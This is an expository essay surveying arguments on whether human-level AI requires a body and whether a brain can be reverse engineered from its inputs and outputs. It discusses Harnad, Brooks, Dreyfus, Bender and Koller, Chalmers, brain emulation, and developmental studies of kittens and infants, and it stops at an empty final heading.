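# Does Human-Level Intelligence Need a Body, and Can a Brain Be Rebuilt from Its Inputs and Outputs?

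## The two arguments and the terms they use

A machine with human-level artificial intelligence, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, could do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about whether a machine could reach that level without perceiving and acting in a world through some kind of body. They also disagree about whether engineers could treat the brain as a device that turns inputs into outputs and rebuild it from that relation, or whether nerve tissue is too intricate for anyone to write the relation down.

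A brain receives signals from the eyes, ears, skin and internal organs, and sends commands, mostly to muscles. The neurons in between are cells that carry brief electrical pulses and pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, usually by releasing a chemical. *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of neurons as about 86 billion in a human, 70 million in a mouse, about 130,000 in a fruit fly and 302 in the roundworm *C. elegans*. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

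The machines in this argument are mostly language models. A language model is an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections, that developers train to predict the next word or a missing word in a very large amount of text. A text-only model is trained only on text, while a multimodal model is also trained on images, video or sound. Neither has a body, though engineers can connect either to a robot. A robot policy is a model that learns from robot data to turn sensor readings into motor commands.

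### What counts as a body

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs et al., 2026), which came out of a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, calls a system embodied if it is autonomous, perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The system may be physical, biological or simulated, so a simulated insect walking over simulated ground counts as embodied. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines embodiment as presence in physical space, but also uses the term "virtual embodiment" for agents in physics simulators.

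The broader usage, which counts simulated bodies, is better because it leaves open whether simulated limbs, obstacles and falls can teach a system what real ones would. If a simulated body is enough, the requirement for a body can be met with computing power and good physics software, without building a robot. A program that browses the web acts and sees the results, but it has no limbs or location, so it has no body in either sense.

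### Four versions of the embodiment requirement

The embodiment requirement is the claim that no system can reach human-level general intelligence without perceiving and acting through a body, though its defenders do not all mean the same thing by it.

The boldest version of the claim that intelligence needs a body is that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes this strong thesis from a weak one, that only some thinking does. Only the strong thesis rules out a thinker without a body. Chalmers rejects it in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), partly because he thinks a being with no senses could still think about arithmetic.

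In the developmental version of the embodiment argument, a mind needs a body to become intelligent. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) traces this version to the "embodiment hypothesis" that the psychologist Linda Smith proposed in 2005, which holds that human thinking and perception develop through continual interaction with the physical environment. This allows that a mature mind could lose its body and keep working. It is standard to separate development from later thinking in this way. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022), for example, discuss the body's role in human development separately from its role in ongoing cognition in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*. Under the developmental version, a machine would need a body during training but perhaps not afterwards.

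Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. They argue that an agent builds a flexible understanding from the experience, rewards and punishments it gets by acting in a world. They also point out that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. This second argument is weak because it shows only that bodies and intelligence can go together. Every agreed example is also made of living cells, but that doesn't show that intelligence requires them. The underlying difficulty, according to Bakshi (2026) in *What General Intelligence Requires*, is that human intelligence is the only instance of general intelligence available for study, so a theorist has to separate what any general intelligence needs from what human intelligence happens to have.

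Ma and Narayanan defend a third position, that intelligence needs grounding but no body. Grounding is a connection between a system's internal symbols and the things they are about. They define intelligence by four properties and ask what each demands:

- Motivation needs some way of ranking states as better or worse, and a ranking has to come from outside the symbols.
- Prediction needs no grounding, since language models already predict text very well.
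- Understanding causes needs interaction, so that the agent learns which of its actions change what.
- Learning from experience needs both a source of value and a way of improving.

They argue that a software agent on the internet could meet all four demands if it had files for memory, tools it wrote itself and a cooperative human who set it a goal, such as earning a sum of money. Other writers use "grounding" more strictly. Chalmers quotes the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, who hold that word meaning must rest on perception and action. In their usage, grounding requires senses.

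The mildest version of the argument for embodiment is only that a body is the practical route to human-level intelligence. Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. A bodiless machine would refute this claim only if it reached human level before any embodied system did.

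### The reverse-engineering argument

The short philosophical form of the argument comes from Chalmers's 2010 paper *The Singularity*. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, an Alignment Forum entry, gives its steps: the human brain is a machine; we will have the capacity to emulate it before long; if we emulate it, there will be AI; so, unless something intervenes, there will be AI before long. Much of the difficulty lies in what "emulate" means. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists the assumptions the project requires. With these added, the argument runs as follows.

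1. The brain is a physical system that turns inputs into outputs, and a computer could in principle compute that relation. If some brain activity is uncomputable, it makes no difference to behaviour.
2. The brain divides into parts for which a functional specification is enough. That is, at some scale it matters only which outputs follow which inputs, and what the part is made of drops out.
3. Researchers can discover those specifications by measurement.
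4. A computer that someone could actually build can run all the parts together.
5. Human intelligence is a matter of what the brain does with its inputs and outputs.

It follows that a machine with human-level intelligence is possible and that copying is one way to make it. Premise 2 depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. The electric currents in a computer chip are messy, but the mess doesn't affect the logic operations they carry out, so one computer can imitate another bit by bit without simulating the currents. In contrast, predicting the large eddies in a turbulent fluid requires tracking the small ones. The argument works only if brains are like chips in this respect.

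How much we can conclude from the argument depends on the size of the part. At the scale of single neurons, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing brain cells one after another with chips that had the same input-output function, and he expected the person to go on talking as before. Haspel and colleagues propose a research programme that applies this idea to *C. elegans*. They would stimulate and record its neurons until they had a function for each neuron and muscle cell that gives its output from the history of its inputs. They would then join the functions together and connect the result to a simulated body.

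The part could instead be a brain region, such as a stretch of cortex, whose inputs and outputs include every incoming and outgoing fibre. Simulating a brain as fewer, larger parts takes less computing. But Sandberg and Bostrom expect the understanding required to rise steeply as the parts get larger, because scientists know the mechanics of molecules well but not what a whole brain area does.

At the largest scale, the part is the entire person. A modeller records what someone sees, hears, says and does, and fits a program to the record without examining the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, because the diary contains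 far less information than the writer's brain and leaves most of the brain's state undetermined.

Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. A system has an internal state *x* that changes under inputs *I* by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and its output is *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with state *X* and rule *F*, simulates the first if the same inputs from a matching start give the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states, so emulation requires the mechanism to match as well as the behaviour. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) sets a stricter standard, requiring an emulator to model every level of the biophysical system, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom require a match at one suitable level.

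A table of momentary stimuli and responses could never specify a brain, because the output depends on *x*, and *x* depends on everything that has happened so far. Copying the inputs and outputs can mean copying every neuron's function and wiring the copies correctly, which gives a mechanistic match down to the level of the neuron. It can also mean copying a whole person's behaviour, which guarantees only a behavioural match.

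### The intricacy objection

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) argues that neuroscience has made premise 2 look much less likely than it once did. She says that evolution has tangled the brain's information processing together with its metabolism, and that many activities besides all-or-nothing electrical pulses contribute to what neurons do. Gases such as nitric oxide diffuse through tissue and alter signalling, and non-neuronal cells called glia regulate synapses. A neuron also changes itself as it works, so a full account of its outputs has to include those changes. The more of these details a specification must include, the fewer things can satisfy it, until only something very like a neuron could.

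Cao also challenges premise 4. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes massive computation, and enough such demands could make a simulation impossible in practice even if it is computable in theory. Cao grants premise 1, that the brain is a physical system.

Haspel and colleagues would answer by including the extra influences in the function. Their specification for each cell covers non-synaptic signalling as well as synapses, and ignores how the cell's biophysics produces the result. That reply is fair only if the function stays short enough to measure, which nobody can establish by argument. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no scale separation existed. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, the consensus was that a model would need detail somewhere between spiking networks and metabolite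 concentrations, though two participants thought protein complexes might have to be included, at least at first. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details matter as an unresolved question.

The purpose of the copy also matters. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of typical human behaviour and learning from one that retains a particular person's memories and skills. A third aim is to equal human ability without imitating a brain at all. The intricacy objection applies to this aim only if human-level ability depends on the brain's own fine organisation. A person can therefore consistently think that no one will ever copy a brain and that someone will soon build a machine as capable as one. Cao does see consequences for artificial intelligence in general, but is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow capacities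 under restricted conditions.

### Where the two disputes meet

A brain's inputs and outputs pass through a body, so anyone who rebuilds a brain has to give it something to sense and move with. Sandberg and Bostrom include a simulated body and surroundings among the things an emulation needs, and they assume that the brain and some parts of the body will be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues mention hormones and other body-wide signals among the inputs a model would have to receive. Someone who believes a brain can be reverse engineered can therefore accept the embodiment requirement and meet it with software. The developmental version of the requirement is not an obstacle either, because a copy of an adult brain would inherit the results of a childhood that the machine never had.

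Both disputes apply to language models. Their training text records the outputs of people who had bodies, but leaves out most of the inputs that prompted those outputs. In that respect, a text-only model is like the diary model, but fitted to millions of writers at once. If it falls short of human ability, the cause could be that it never sensed anything, or that written outputs reveal too little about the process that produced them. Adding images tests the first explanation better than the second because images supply some of the missing inputs, but they also increase the total amount of data.

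### Definitions that decide the answer

Some definitions of human-level AI include physical work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Those tasks include physical ones such as plumbing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among five tests of general intelligence. *Physical AI* (2026) reserves the term "Physical AGI" for a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and different bodies.

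Other definitions leave out such work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, review nine earlier proposals and conclude that physical ability adds to a system's generality but should not be a prerequisite for AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt tests from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities but exclude motor skills and touch, to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives a version of that theory with sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six of these, all physical or sensory.

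They still include some perception. Vision and hearing are two of their ten domains, each worth a tenth of the score, so a text-only model cannot score above 80 per cent however well it reasons. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored zero in both. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored four of the ten points for vision and six of the ten for hearing.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticises Morris and colleagues for excluding embodied tasks without explanation, and calls the preference for mental over physical work a choice of values. That choice affects whether a system qualifies. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of definitions and finds that the result depends on which family the judge applies.

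If human-level AI must be able to cook, then it needs a body, but for a reason that has nothing to do with thinking. If physical tasks do not count, it might still need a body to learn what the remaining tasks require, a possibility that Morris and colleagues leave open. The definition of intelligence can also affect the answer. Fellous and colleagues suggest describing it as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce, which favours creatures with bodies. Ma and Narayanan leave physical intuition out of their four properties and acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. Evidence can answer the narrower question of whether a system without a body can match people at tasks that do not themselves require one.

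| Position | What it leads one to expect |
|---|---|
| A body is part of thinking | Bodiless systems stay below human level even on non-physical tasks, whatever their training data |
| A body is needed for development | Systems that never acted through a body fall short; a mind that loses sensation late keeps most of its abilities |
| Only grounding is needed | Software agents that act and get feedback can reach human level without any body |
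| A body is the practical route | Systems with bodies get there sooner or more cheaply, but others can follow |
| Reverse engineering will work | Beyond some level of detail, adding more biology stops improving a brain model |
| Neural tissue is too intricate | Added detail keeps changing the results; models succeed at narrow tasks and fail as whole brains |

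## Philosophical arguments on whether thinking requires senses and a body

Philosophers argued about whether thought depends on the senses long before computers existed. Aristotle said that the soul never thinks without an image, and Hume said that all simple ideas derive from impressions. Descartes held that the pure intellect thinks independently of the senses. The modern debate is mostly about four arguments. Harnad's and Bender and Koller's are about what gives words their meaning, and strictly they show at most a need for contact with the world, not for a body. Brooks and Dreyfus argue that a body is necessary.

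### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, argued against the theory that the mind is a symbol system, meaning a set of arbitrary tokens that a machine combines by explicit rules based only on their shapes. People can interpret the tokens as standing for things, but Harnad asked how they could mean anything to the machine itself. One of his examples came from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering Chinese messages by following rules for manipulating the characters. The answers could pass for a native speaker's, although the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules would understand nothing either.

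Harnad's example is a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. An adult would struggle to learn the language from it, though codebreakers have done something similar by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. A learner with no first language would only pass from one meaningless string to another. In a footnote, Harnad extends the claim to the whole of Chinese literature, arguing in effect that more text would not help. The example therefore fits text-only language models well, even though it dates from 1990.

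He also proposed a way out of the circle. The senses supply analogue copies of what reaches the eye, which let a creature tell one horse shape from another. A neural network then learns which features of the copies distinguish horses from mules and everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both connected to sensory features in this way, the description "horse with stripes" can give the meaning of "zebra" to someone who has never seen one. Only an elementary stock of words needs direct sensory contact, and other words can get their meaning from definitions.

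The argument's premises are that symbols cannot get their meaning from other symbols alone and that a sensory connection can supply what is missing. Even if both are true, they do not show that a system without meaning would also lack ability, and this is the argument's weakest point. Harnad recognized this gap and called grounding a problem for models of the human mind and "not for AI in general", because a symbol system that already did everything its builders wanted would not need intrinsic meaning. He did suspect that ungrounded systems would perform worse. As evidence, he cited programs that could describe a scene and answer questions about it but did not know that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He expected such blunders to keep appearing no matter how many facts programmers added. He set motor skills aside, assuming that his account of the senses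 would also apply to them.

Harnad's argument may not apply to neural networks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he directed it only at symbolic AI, and Harnad himself listed freedom from the grounding problem among the strengths of neural networks. But the networks he had in mind received sensory input, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accepts that an analogous problem arises for a model that receives only text. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad still maintains that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that would connect its words to things, though he also says that anyone honest would admit to being surprised by what it does without that grounding.

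### Brooks's robots

Early mobile robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a path inside the model and then moved. They were extremely slow and worked only in surroundings that engineers had specially prepared. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described a robot, Allen, that continually took new sonar readings instead of using a stored map. It ran simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, in parallel without a central planner. Allen outperformed one of the older robots on comparable tasks with much less computation. A companion paper, *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), reports a series of such robots running unsupervised in ordinary offices.

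Brooks gave two reasons why an intelligent system needs a body. First, only a physical robot can be shown to cope with the real world, because a designer working in simulation can always assume away noisy sensors and unreliable motors. Second, if each symbol in a system is explained by other symbols, the explanations have to end somewhere, and they can end only at physical contact with the world. Both reasons rest on his view that reasoning needs a basis in perception and movement, which took far longer to evolve.

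The point about proof is sound, but it shows only that a machine needs a body to demonstrate physical competence. The point about regress repeats Harnad's argument and leaves the same gap between meaning and ability. The embodiment requirement therefore rests on the evolutionary claim, which is the least secure of the three. The order in which abilities appeared in one lineage shows only how intelligence arose once. Every intermediate creature also had to survive and breed, a constraint that engineers don't face. In the same paper, Brooks warned against following biology too closely, because evolution patches new systems together from old ones and much of the result may be vestigial.

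Critics replied to Brooks at the time. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do. *Intelligence without Robots* argues that AI research does not need robots, because operating systems and databases are also real environments and are cheaper to experiment in. Brooks denied that his approach would have to be combined with conventional reasoning to reach human intelligence, but said that whether he was right was an empirical question.

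### Dreyfus on know-how

Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot state the rules they follow to stay upright. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his 1972 critique of artificial intelligence on this difference between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. Following Martin Heidegger, he argued that everyday intelligence depends on a background of practical, bodily know-how that nobody can write out as a list of facts. The programs of the time worked from explicit facts and rules and had no bodies, so in his view they lacked this background altogether.

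The premise that skill is not a list of rules has held up well, but it is much less clear that only a body can supply the skill. Neural networks also learn without anyone writing rules for them, so the failure of rule-based programs does not automatically extend to them. Chalmers, who discusses Dreyfus briefly, suggests that training on a very large amount of text may already give a language model much of the Heideggerian background, because engineers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt such models to control a body with only brief further training. That further training involves a body, so the observation shows that text is good preparation for know-how rather than a substitute for it. Dreyfus's argument also assumes that intellectual work draws on skills like riding a bicycle. If it does not, a machine could lack those skills without falling short at intellectual work.

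### Bender and Koller's octopus

The best-known argument about language models comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers can use them to convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. Intents are about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A model trained only to predict text is given the expressions but never the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation between them, however much text it is trained on.

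Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to in similar exchanges. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. When they gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

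A second example tests meaning without reasoning. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but its training data doesn't show what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller say it would be absurd to expect this model to execute a program and give the right output, because the code alone doesn't include the information needed to do that.

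They anticipate the reply that an octopus with enough text might keep producing good answers without knowing what they mean. They respond that people constantly form new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a child who has learned to add can answer new sums without memorising an infinite list. Similarly, a predictor that had learned from many descriptions how ropes, levers and bears behave could answer a new question about them. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large bodies of text partly mirror the world, so learning the statistics of words is also a way of learning about things, and it credits language models with an elementary form of understanding. How much a predictor can learn this way depends on how much of the world a text record determines, which the octopus story does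 not address.

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 experiment in which language models passed the Turing test, where judges try to tell a machine from a person in written conversation. They take the result as proof that the statistics of language are enough to predict language extremely well. Bender and Koller could answer that those models had learned from more than form. Developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, and Bender and Koller had already conceded that some code comes with tests that pair inputs with outputs, which would give a learner partial grounding. This answer is fair, but it means their argument applies to few current systems, since hardly anyone now builds a conversational system from text prediction alone.

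The octopus thought experiment does not show that a machine needs a body. Bender and Koller accept that people can talk meaningfully about bank accounts and computer file systems. They also expect that photographs, or records of which conversations succeeded, could supply some of what plain text lacks.

### Chalmers's pure thinker

Chalmers finds a common premise in these arguments, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. It holds that, necessarily, anything that thinks at a given time was able to sense at that time or earlier. He counts receiving outside inputs, having sensory experience, using image-like representations and having bodily senses all as sensing. Because more thinkers meet this broad definition, the thesis is harder to refute. The thesis covers every possible thinker, not only humans. Aquinas and Aristotle thought that humans need the senses to think, but they made an exception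 for angels.

The claim that every possible thinker needs senses is false if even one exception is possible. Chalmers proposes the pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never had any senses and lacks even mental imagery. The idea goes back to the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart, who would still affirm that he exists. The floating man has senses but cannot use them, so Chalmers instead imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs that thinks about arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

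Chalmers then argues that anything conceivable on the face of it is possible unless there is a defeater, meaning some fact that undermines the inference. To rule out the pure thinker, an opponent has to show that all thought, not just some, involves something sensory. He goes through five theories that might show this and finds each plausible only in its weaker form.

Strong concept empiricism holds that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or representation. This is believable for *red* but much less so for *two*. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have defended the view for human concepts in general, but Chalmers thinks the evidence favours a mixture of sensory and non-sensory concepts, with mathematical concepts among the non-sensory ones. Evidence about humans would not settle the question for machines, and even Barsalou allows that an AI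 system might have concepts with no sensory basis.

Strong externalism is the view that all thought depends on relations to the thinker's environment. Hilary Putnam's arguments make this persuasive for *water*, since someone on a planet whose rivers held a different liquid would be thinking about that liquid when they used the word "water". Tyler Burge added that even a person's grasp of *two* can depend on other people, if the person defers to them about what the word means. But a thinker who defers to nobody could apparently still think that two plus two is four.

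The extended mind thesis, which Chalmers developed with Andy Clark, is that tools such as notebooks are parts of some people's thinking. They argued for it by comparing the tool with a process inside the head, so they assumed that some thinking happens entirely inside the head. The last two candidates are the strong embodied thesis and its enactive counterpart, according to which motor action is part of all thinking. Chalmers grants that doing arithmetic may require mental action, but he sees little reason to think it requires the ability to move a limb, and he cites recent reviews that favour the weaker versions. He gives these two theses only a paragraph, though they are the closest of the five to the embodiment requirement.

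The pure thinker would still have a limited mind. It could think about logic, numbers, causes, its own existence and the possibility of other thinkers, and it could form scientific hypotheses in terms of abstract quantities and laws. It could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or know what it is like to dance or ride a bicycle. Chalmers suspects that it would have a mathematical conception of space but would lack whatever people get from seeing and moving through it. It could think of a particular person or substance outside itself only by description, as whatever fits certain conditions.

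Language removes some of these limits. Chalmers adds text input and output to get what he calls a pure thinker/talker, which is much closer to a language model. After reading enough about Barack Obama, it could think about him, just as people think about public figures they know only from newspapers. The name reaches it through a chain of speakers that began with Obama, and Chalmers thinks this connection is enough. The thinker/talker could also use the word *red* knowledgeably by relying on people who see colours, as a colour scientist who had lived only in a black-and-white room could, but it would not have the full concept.

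Chalmers does not think that this must hurt its performance. He expects that a text-only model and a multimodal one would do equally well on questions put in words if both were powerful enough and had the same information, one in words and the other partly in pictures. Experiments that add images to language models can test that expectation. The condition of equal information matters a great deal, because the ordinary text on which models train does not describe everything a picture contains, although such a description is possible in principle.

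### From conceivable to possible

Conceivability is a poor guide to possibility when people know little about the thing they are conceiving. In 1700 a careful chemist could have imagined that water was an element. Nothing then known ruled this out, so by Chalmers's principle the chemist would have had reason to call it possible. But if water is by its nature a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, it was never possible, and nobody had yet found the defeater. Chalmers calls his own arguments far from conclusive and accepts that someone might similarly discover a hidden essence of thinking that ties it to the senses.

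Chalmers has a second defence, which matters more than the first for a question about intelligence. Suppose scientists found that all human thinking involves some sensory state, and decided to reserve the word "thinking" for processes that include it. A machine without that state might still meet every other condition. Chalmers says that such a machine would be "schminking", and that for most purposes schminking would be as good as thinking. If a machine can prove theorems and plan experiments, refusing to call this thinking doesn't change what it can do.

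A harder problem is whether the imagined machine, which has no inputs or outputs, is thinking about numbers at all. One person examining its states might interpret them as steps in a proof about primes, while another might find a different interpretation that fitted just as well. On Harnad's view, only the interpreter would be thinking about numbers. Chalmers holds that logical and mathematical concepts get their content mainly from their role inside the thinker. On his account, a state means *plus* because of how it combines with other states. The pure thinker is easy to conceive for anyone who accepts this account, but others will say that the description only sounds coherent. The thought experiment therefore cannot settle the disagreement over whether internal role is enough to fix meaning.

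A stronger challenge to the sense-thought thesis is a case in which a woman loses all her senses in middle age but continues to think, and an exact physical duplicate of her then comes into existence. The duplicate has never sensed anything, but it is hard to deny that it thinks unless one believes that every thought requires a history of contact with the world. Chalmers mentions such cases, which go back to a 1966 article by Peter Unger, only in a note about how to word the thesis. The duplicate is not a pure thinker, because it may still have visual imagery. But it is an exception to the rule that a thinker must once have had senses, and a successful brain emulation would be a similar case. Cao's doubts about copying neurons bear on whether anyone could make such a duplicate, but they don't settle whether it would think.

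### Grounding with or without a body

Researchers still disagree about whether thinking requires senses and a body. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restates Harnad's position using verbs such as *kick* and *swallow*, which name things children can do before they know the words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* drops the word "understanding" to avoid a merely verbal dispute, which is sensible if the question is what machines can do.

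Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. Theorists such as the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio instead root intelligence in a living body's need to keep itself alive. Ma and Narayanan respond that survival is a difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently difficult goal in a rich digital environment could serve the same purpose. They answer the objection that a computer is itself a body by arguing that its physical form makes no difference to what it computes.

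Ma and Narayanan's conclusion goes further than their argument. Even if each of the four abilities by which they define intelligence can exist without a body, it does not follow that one bodiless agent could have all of them at a human level. In their main example, the software agent that earns money online gets help from a human who transfers funds, verifies the agent's identity and gets past checks designed to block bots. They stipulate that this person only follows instructions and contributes no ideas. The help does not count against the agent's intelligence, since a company director also acts largely through other people, but the agent still reaches parts of its world through a human body.

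Fellous and colleagues, also writing in January 2026, take the opposite view. Besides the arguments from experience and from known examples, they argue that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of humans, and that all of these animals have bodies. This argument is open to the same objection as Brooks's point about evolution. They also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. This distinction matters to whether intelligence requires a body only if the simulated kind fails at something. If a system could do the full range of human intellectual work, calling its intelligence simulated would describe how it worked, or perhaps its inner experience, but would not identify anything it could not do.

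Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue in *A Call for Embodied AI* that language models do not care about the truth, and so cannot revise what they know or seek out valuable new information. They attribute the models' tendency to invent plausible falsehoods to the same indifference. As a remedy, they propose an agent that lives in the world and keeps learning from it. It isn't clear that the body is what would solve the problem, since a robot running a fixed program learns nothing, and a program that updated itself from its mistakes would learn without a body.

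Paolo and colleagues use "embodied" more broadly than most people would. They count anything that perceives, affects and learns from its environment, including an intelligent router that manages traffic in a telecommunications network. They expect that future language models serving as personal assistants could be embodied agents in a world of symbols. Ma and Narayanan's internet agent is also embodied by that standard, and both groups recommend building rather similar systems, though their conclusions appear opposed. Fellous and colleagues require more, since a body in their sense has a physical form with constraints, but they accept a simulated one. They still disagree with Ma and Narayanan about whether an agent has to deal with something like physics, or whether websites, files and people are enough.

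Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that a machine needs a body both to reach human-level intelligence and to convince anyone that it has. They point out that no test for AGI is widely accepted, so people will have to judge for themselves, and a system that works only in language or cannot succeed in the real world would not persuade them. This second argument is similar to Brooks's demand for physical proof. It depends on the judges as well as the machine, and those who exclude physical work from their definition of AGI have no reason to accept it.

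### Possible, difficult and likely

If Chalmers is right, a thinker without senses is possible, but an engineer would still not know how to make one, how much data it would need, or whether a thinking robot would come first. Chalmers himself thinks that a human born with no working senses would very probably never develop the ability to think, given ordinary biology and present medicine. Such a person could be a pure thinker in principle but have no practical way of becoming one. The developmental version of the embodiment requirement can therefore survive his argument if it is a claim about how minds can actually form. Arguments for the requirement are limited too, because a machine might pass every written examination even if Harnad is right that text alone gives it no intrinsic meaning.

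Even very able people have guessed wrong about which route is practical. Brooks recounts that in 1948, when Alan Turing considered which human abilities a machine might acquire first, he thought that learning languages depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion". He recommended starting with games and codebreaking, which need little contact with the outside world. Language models have since reached human or superhuman performance on a wide range of language tasks, according to Fellous and colleagues, who themselves believe that general intelligence requires a body.

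## Evidence from people and animals with missing senses or movement

Nobody can test the developmental version of the embodiment requirement directly, because that would mean raising a child without a body. But some people and animals grow up without a particular sense or kind of movement, and psychologists have measured how this affects what they can do.

### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

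In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein took ten pairs of kittens that they had raised mostly in the dark. For three hours a day they put each pair in a lighted carousel, where one kitten walked and a mechanical linkage carried the other, so that both saw roughly the same moving scene. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop beneath one side and a deep drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had been carried showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to move itself to develop normal visual skills. The carried kittens recovered after 48 hours of moving freely in the light.

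Supporters of embodied cognition often cite this experiment, but *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reports that it was particularly hard to replicate. In 1988 Walk and colleagues suspected that the carried kittens had simply paid less attention. They let some kittens watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to tell deep from shallow without walking, while kittens that had just as much light but nothing to hold their attention did not. This shows that walking was not essential, but not that a motionless animal could learn to see depth, because all the kittens could still move their heads and eyes.

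A 1970 follow-up by Hein and colleagues helps show what the carried kittens lacked. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it was carried. It later avoided the cliff when using the first eye but not when using the second. The kittens seem to have learned a connection between the signals from one eye and the movements of their own legs, because a general idea of depth or danger learned from walking should have been available with either eye open.

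Held had found something similar in adults. People wearing prisms that shifted the whole scene sideways learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair or if they steered the wheelchair themselves. Other laboratories then found that people adapted equally well whether they moved themselves or were moved, and a few found that people adapted without moving. According to Bermejo and colleagues, most researchers had concluded by the late 1970s that active movement helps people adapt but is not necessary.

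Studies of infants fit this pattern. The psychologist Joseph Campos and colleagues lowered babies towards the deep side of a visual cliff and recorded their heart rates. Heart rates rose, a sign of fear, in babies who could crawl but not in those who could not yet crawl. Babies who had moved around in a wheeled walker before they could crawl reacted like crawlers, which suggests that the experience of moving mattered more than age. But Karen Adolph, who studies how infants learn to move, found that babies who have learned to avoid a risky drop when crawling do not automatically avoid it when they start to walk, and have to learn again what each surface allows them to do.

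All of these experiments measured how well vision guides movement. They are good evidence that a robot would learn to walk more safely by walking, but they did not test reasoning, language or memory for facts.

### What blind people know about appearance

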